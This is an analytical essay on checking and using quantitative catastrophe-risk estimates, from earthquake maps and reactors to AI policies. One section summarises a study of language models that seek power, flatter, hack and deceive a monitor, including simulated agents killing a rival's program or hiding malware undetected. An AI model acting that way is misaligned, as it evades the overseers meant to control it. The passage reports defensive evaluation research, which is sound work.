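Suppose a developer puts the annual rate of some catastrophe at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 1%. They could wait and see who is right. The chance of n quiet years is e^(−0.001n) if the developer is right and e^(−0.01n) if the critic is, so n quiet years shift the odds towards the developer by a factor of

e^(−0.001n) / e^(−0.01n) = e^(0.009n).

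Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take ln(20)/0.009, or about 333, years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would shift the odds tenfold towards the critic, offsetting the evidence from about 256 of those years.

| Rival annual rates | Quiet years needed to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1 | Shift towards the higher rate after one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.05 | 7 | 10 times |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 33 | 10 times |
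| 0.01 and 0.005 | 599 | 2 times |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 333 | 10 times |
| 0.0001 and 0.00001 | 33,000 | 10 times |

They can therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe, because that outcome has a 90% chance even if the critic is right.

### Checks that give an answer sooner

Some parts of an estimate concern events that happen often enough to count. In the earlier example of an attack on a power grid, the analyst expected staff to catch intruders in the control systems 2.7 times a year. Suppose another analyst expected 0.27. If staff catch three groups in the first year, the odds in favour of the first analyst's estimate rise by a factor of 10³ × e^(−2.43), or about 88. But so few attempts reach the last step in the chain that the first analyst could be right about every earlier step and still be wrong about the blackout rate by a factor of ten.

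For yes-or-no questions, organisers can use the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 2.3 and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6. The event shifts the odds in favour of the first forecaster by a factor of 10, and the difference between their scores, 2.3, is the natural logarithm of that factor. The more common Brier score, which uses squared errors, barely differs between small probabilities. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.000001 if the event doesn't happen, and both get about 1 if it does.

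Analysts can also test the part of an exceedance curve that covers frequent events. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* pools about fifty years of records from 143 stations and compares the number of times shaking passed a given level with the number each model predicted. All three models predicted too many exceedances at the shortest return period. At longer return periods the records were compatible with the models, but this was a weak test because there were so few exceedances. Even if every station had run for fifty years, a level with a 2,475-year return period would produce only about three exceedances, and one large earthquake could cause all of them.

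The best place to test a curve is the highest level of harm that still occurs fairly often. On the illustrative curve for AI losses, the heaviest and lightest tails both predicted two losses of $10 million or more a year, so counting those losses doesn't help us choose between them. For losses of $100 million or more, they predicted 0.50 and 0.063 a year, and seven years without such a loss would favour the lighter tail by 20 to 1. At $10 billion, it would take 95 years without a loss to reach the same ratio.

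Sensitivity analysis needs no new events. The analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the estimate changes. The input ranges below are invented to illustrate this for the grid attack, which had a rate of 0.015 a year.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Blackouts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 30 to 80 | 0.009 to 0.024 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.010 to 0.020 |
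| Chance of lasting damage | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.3 | 0.0015 to 0.09 |

If the grid operator will tolerate at most 0.05 blackouts a year, only the last input could push the estimate over the limit by itself, so the operator should pay for a study of repair times before paying for a better count of attackers. The analyst should also vary several inputs together, since they may be wrong in the same direction. Varying the inputs doesn't test whether the chain has the right steps.

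Giving the same question to independent teams tests the choice of steps. In the European ASSURANCE project, which Lauridsen and colleagues described in 2002, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant and differed widely on how often the same accidents would happen. A client who had hired one team would have seen only that team's range. Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they all use the same test results or base rates, but disagreement shows that at least some of the ranges are too narrow.

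### Earthquake maps after the earthquakes

Seismologists have argued publicly the longest about whether such estimates work. Japan's 2010 hazard map gave parts of the Tohoku coast less than a 0.1% chance of damaging shaking within 30 years, and shaking that strong occurred within two years. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traced the error to an assumption that separate segments of the offshore trench would not rupture together. The mapmakers expected an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off one part of that coast and gave it a 99% chance within 30 years. In March 2011, five segments ruptured together in a magnitude 9 earthquake, which released about 150 times as much energy as the one they expected. The tsunami went over ten-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

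The historical record seemed to support the assumption. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950, so most trenches had no example on record. A widely accepted theory predicted that some trenches would never produce one. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted that theory, but the map did not yet reflect this.

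Other earthquake maps have also badly underestimated the hazard. Stein and Friedrich (2014) cite the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which occurred on a fault that a 2001 map showed as low hazard, and the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, where the ground shook much harder than that area's map predicted for the next 10,000 years.

Cases like these can occur even when a hazard map is correct. Suppose 3,000 areas around the world shake independently, and each truly has a 0.1% chance of strong shaking in 30 years. On average, about one of them will shake strongly every ten years, and critics will write about that one. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated shaking histories of an area with a map made from the same parameters. The map was right on average, but individual histories varied widely,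 and rare large earthquakes shook the ground much harder than the map showed. The paper concludes that mapmakers do the calculation correctly (verification), but that it is harder to establish whether the maps forecast real shaking (validation).

Chance is a poor explanation for the Tohoku error, though, because Stein and colleagues traced it to a mistaken assumption. Seismologists disagree about whether the whole method is at fault. Geller argued in 2011 that Japan should discard its map and the methods used to make it, partly because earthquakes that killed ten or more people since 1979 had struck areas the map rated as fairly safe. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, replied that this argument confuses where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground is likely to shake at a given site.

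Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, went further, arguing that nobody has ever validated the method by objective testing, that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics, and that no existing method gives reliable estimates. They quote a defender who wrote of its successful use in countless studies, and suspect that "success" there meant that a client or regulator had accepted the result. But they concede that many of the available test sets are too small to have much statistical power. That weakens both sides' arguments, because such tests are unlikely to reveal errors in a hazard map, so passing them is little evidence that the map is accurate.

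More recent work supports the method. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, found that maps of California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France all seemed to predict stronger shaking than people had experienced. Most of the gap came from the comparison, because the equations that convert the maps' physical units into the scale historians use for damage work poorly for very strong shaking. Stein, who had led the 2012 critique, also worked on this study. In Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024), he recalls that the team began the project ten years earlier suspecting serious problems with the maps. He now sees no fundamental problem, although maps of particular areas may still be poor. Comparing a forecast of "severe AI incidents"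 with a database that defines them differently could lead to a similar mistake.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the rate of core melts at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. The world has since had three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, 12,500 reactor-years would produce 0.6 events on average, and the chance of three or more would be 2.6%. The study covered two American plants, so the comparison with all the world's reactors is not entirely fair, but it suggests that its estimate was too low for reactors in general.

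A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the stated error ranges were far too narrow. The NRC withdrew its support from parts of the study in January 1979. The study's ranking of causes has held up better than its overall probabilities. It ranked small equipment faults and operator errors above the giant pipe break that regulators worried about most, and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with such faults and errors.

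The Space Shuttle gives a clearer verdict because the rival estimates were so far apart. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 per flight, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Challenger was the 25th flight. Twenty-four safe flights followed by a loss favour the engineers' figure by

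(0.01 / 0.00001) × (0.99 / 0.99999)²⁴ = 786 to 1.

By the end of the Space Shuttle programme, with two losses in 135 flights, the odds were about 263,000 to 1 in favour of a risk of 1 in 100 per flight over 1 in 100,000. A short record can therefore refute an estimate that is a thousand times too low, but it is much worse at confirming one that is roughly right. The first 25 flights fit a risk of 1 in 10 about as well as 1 in 100, and NASA engineers later calculated that the risk on the early flights had been nearer to 1 in 10.

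### How forecasts about AI have turned out

None of the catastrophes in the 2022 forecasting tournament has happened, but by the arithmetic above, that is almost no evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. Participants also forecast nearer and more ordinary events, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored those forecasts in 2025. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Both groups also expected slower progress than occurred on three other benchmarks. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

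The Olympiad result alone shifts the odds towards the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Multiplying the shifts from all four questions would be wrong, because someone who underestimates AI progress will probably miss on all of them. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on near-term questions and the size of a person's long-range risk estimate.

These results are relevant to only one input to the catastrophe forecasts, the speed of AI progress. Disagreement about speed explains only part of the gap between the two groups. The rest comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, which no benchmark has tested.

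### A score that predicts simulated failures

Another way to check an estimate early is to test whether cheap measurements predict expensive ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 language models 29 short evaluation tasks. They grouped the results into three factors, each scored from 0 to 1. Motive (M) covers tendencies such as power-seeking and flattery, capability (C) covers skills such as hacking, and evasion (E) covers behaviour such as deceiving a monitor. The overall score is the product,

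M × C × E,

on the reasoning that loss of control requires all three. A model that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.12, which lies inside the range of 0.06 to 0.17 that they observed.

The 13 models were then run through 400 longer simulated cases, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory can kill a competing agent's program. A run counted as a failure only if the agent took the dangerous action and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

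When Huang and colleagues compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.57. Within the four groups of scenarios, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. A correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 71% of the variation between models, and one of 0.57 for about 32% of the variation between model-scenario pairs. The sample is also small. It has 13 models, and five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the models may not be independent. Even if they were, the 95% range for the main correlation would run from about 0.54 to 0.95.

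The correlation also doesn't measure how often the models failed. It would still be 0.84 if every model had failed a hundred times less often. The study therefore supports using the score to rank models, but it doesn't give a probability that any of them will escape control.

The short tasks and the long cases also resemble each other. Some of the short tasks measure whether a model can do something risky without a monitor noticing, which is what counts as failure in the long cases. The researchers built each scenario by combining one trait from each factor. In a published example, the agent's standing instructions were to hide a copy of malicious software, so failure there partly measures obedience to a harmful instruction. Nobody has real loss-of-control events to compare the score with, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated it only on contained simulations.

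A better sign is that the diagnosis helped the team reduce failures. When they fine-tuned one Qwen model only on the motives where it had scored badly, its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives reduced the rate by the same amount but damaged the model's general abilities more. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate further, to 22%.

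### Limits in other industries

An estimate can guide a decision only when someone has set a limit on acceptable risk. The best-known limit is aviation's, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to regulators' guidance, serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided that rate equally among them to get a limit of one per billion hours for each.

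The limit of one per billion applies to each type of failure, and the limit for the aircraft as a whole is 100 times higher. For errors in software design, regulators ask manufacturers for a strict development process rather than proof of such a figure, because they don't consider the probability of those errors measurable. An AI developer who invokes the aviation standard would be applying a numerical limit to software errors, which aviation exempts from it.

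Under the NRC's safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year when the NRC set the goal, so the goal allows a reactor to add 5 in 10 million a year. Because this added risk is hard to calculate, analysts commonly use a simpler benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met that benchmark, there would be one such event about every 23 years on average.

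Some limits are exceedance curves. Dutch planners use a guide value of 10⁻³/N² a year for accidents that kill at least N members of the public near a hazardous site. The limit falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, because people mind one accident with 100 deaths more than ten accidents with 10 deaths each. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a limit at a single point in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its rate is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter.

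The table also includes two figures from the essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. A former oil-industry engineer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI.

| Field | Limit or accepted level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 per billion flight hours | One type of catastrophic failure |
| American reactors | 1 in 10,000 a year | Core damage at one reactor |
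| British industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident with 50 or more deaths |
| Dutch industrial sites | 1 in 10 million a year | An accident with 100 or more deaths |
| Oil refineries | Roughly 1 in 10,000 a year | One death from a single source of risk |
| NASA | 1 in 270 per mission | Loss of the crew |

An estimated failure rate can be within a limit even when the actual rate exceeds it. According to the essay, the actual failure rate of crewed launches is nearly 1%, well above NASA's threshold.

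These limits don't transfer directly to AI. Each covers one reactor, site or mission, and someone would have to decide whether the AI equivalent is a model, a company or the whole industry. They also assume that the worst accident stays near its source. The Dutch formula would set a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year for an accident that kills a million people, and nobody could show that any technology meets that limit.

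### Limits for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack costing more than a given amount by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold sets what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds.

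The middle step works backward from the limit to a capability threshold. Suppose a company will accept at most one successful attack of some kind in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, and that criminals make 100 attempts a year. An attempt may then succeed at most 0.02/100 of the time, or once in 5,000. Suppose also that experts think attackers would succeed once in 10,000 attempts with a model that solves medium-difficulty hacking tasks, and once in 2,000 with one that solves the hardest. The company should then require new safeguards before it releases a model that solves the hardest tasks. This rule contains no probabilities and is easy to test. But if criminals actually make 1,000 attempts a year, even the weaker model exceeds the limit fivefold, and the company could not tell this from the capability threshold alone.

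Developers who sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks. They can give the result as a number, a range or a verbal rating such as "moderate". They must also define tiers of risk and explain in advance when they would find a risk acceptable. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also use risk estimates. Neither the code nor the Californian law sets a maximum probability. The Californian law requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds but lets them choose the levels.

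Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on its probability. A model reaches one of the framework's thresholds if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two careful people could disagree about what help is "meaningful", and a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to interpret the word so that the model stays below the threshold.

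Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in February 2026, relies on published risk reports. In a 2025 pilot report, the company judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. One reader could take that wording to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. The engineer who wrote the essay for MIRI knew of no major developer that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards.

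A company that did publish an estimate would also have to choose which figure, such as the median or the mean, to compare with its limit. On the illustrative curve, the rate of $10 billion losses has a median of 0.002 a year and a mean of 0.0074, so a limit of 0.005 would fall between them. The NRC made this choice in advance by telling analysts to compare mean estimates with its goals.

### Should such an uncertain number decide a release?

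Suppose an analyst puts the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.1%, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, but it could be as low as $100 million or as high as $10 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk for $50 million a year is worth buying anywhere in that range. If the safeguard costs $2 billion a year, the answer depends on where in the range the probability lies. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, the average probability is about 0.27% and the expected loss is $2.7 billion, so the safeguard is narrowly worth buying, but a modest change in the shape of the tail would reverse that conclusion. An estimate with a hundredfold range can therefore settle some decisions but not others, and the analyst has to do the calculation to find out which.

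Supporters of quantification also argue that disagreements are easier to notice when people use numbers. Two directors who both call a risk "low" may find that one means 1% and the other 0.001%. Supporters add that comparisons are often more reliable than estimates of the total risk. If an analyst has guessed the last step of a chain ten times too low, her estimates with safeguard A and with safeguard B are both ten times too low, but their ratio is still right. The ratio is wrong only if the error affects one safeguard more than the other.

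Opponents reply that people forget the range and remember the number. Mulargia and colleagues quote the hydrologist Klemeš, who warned in 1989 that people will generally make worse decisions when wrong flood probabilities are presented to them as good ones than when they know that no good estimate exists. Critics in the conference volume *GNGTS 2017* object that logic trees turn experts' opinions into "probabilities" without adding any knowledge. Organisations may also keep using figures they know are useless. Stein and colleagues repeat a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their forecasts for the month ahead were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning.

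Users may also choose a model because they prefer its result. According to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, an unnamed catastrophe modeller told the *Financial Times* that insurers will generally buy the model "that produces a lower loss estimate" because it lets them do more business. This is one person's opinion of their customers, but the incentive is real, and choosing the lowest estimate biases the result even if every modeller is honest. If five unbiased models are each typically off by a factor of three, the lowest estimate will be about 3.6 times too low on average. A developer that commissions several risk assessments and publishes the most favourable one introduces the same bias.

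Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove these problems. A company can stretch the word "meaningful" as easily as it can choose a convenient model, and the stretching is harder for outsiders to detect. If an estimate's whole range lies on one side of a limit set beforehand, the estimate is a reasonable basis for the decision. If the range extends to both sides of the limit, the analyst has shown only that the evidence can't establish that the risk is acceptable. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Aviation and nuclear regulators put it on the company that wants to operate. Until a regulator does the same for AI, developers will in effect decide for themselves who bears it.

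### A checklist for judging a published estimate

1. What exactly is the event? Look for a threshold of harm, a list of systems and safeguards, a date, and a rule for deciding whether it happened. Without them nobody can ever score the estimate.
2. What is the rate per? A chance per query, per model or per company has to go through a conversion before anyone compares it with a limit on the yearly risk to the public.
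3. Is it the total risk or the risk that AI adds, and what is the baseline?
4. Does the estimate come with a range, and does the range allow for errors in the model as well as chance? A narrow range on a question without data is a warning sign.
5. Which input moves the answer most? Find the evidence for that one before reading about the others.
6. What does the calculation treat as independent? Check for steps with a common cause, and for copies of a model that share a flaw.
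7. Could the model have recognised the tests, and do the tests resemble real use?
8. Which parts has anyone checked against events, and could they have failed the check? "No catastrophe so far" is a check that almost any estimate would pass.
9. If the figure is below about 1 in 100,000, does it include the chance that the analysis itself is wrong?
10. Who produced it, and what would a higher number have cost them? Ask whether they fixed the method and the limit before they saw the result, and whether an independent team has tried the same question.
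11. When does it expire? A new model, wider access or a surprising incident should each trigger a new estimate.
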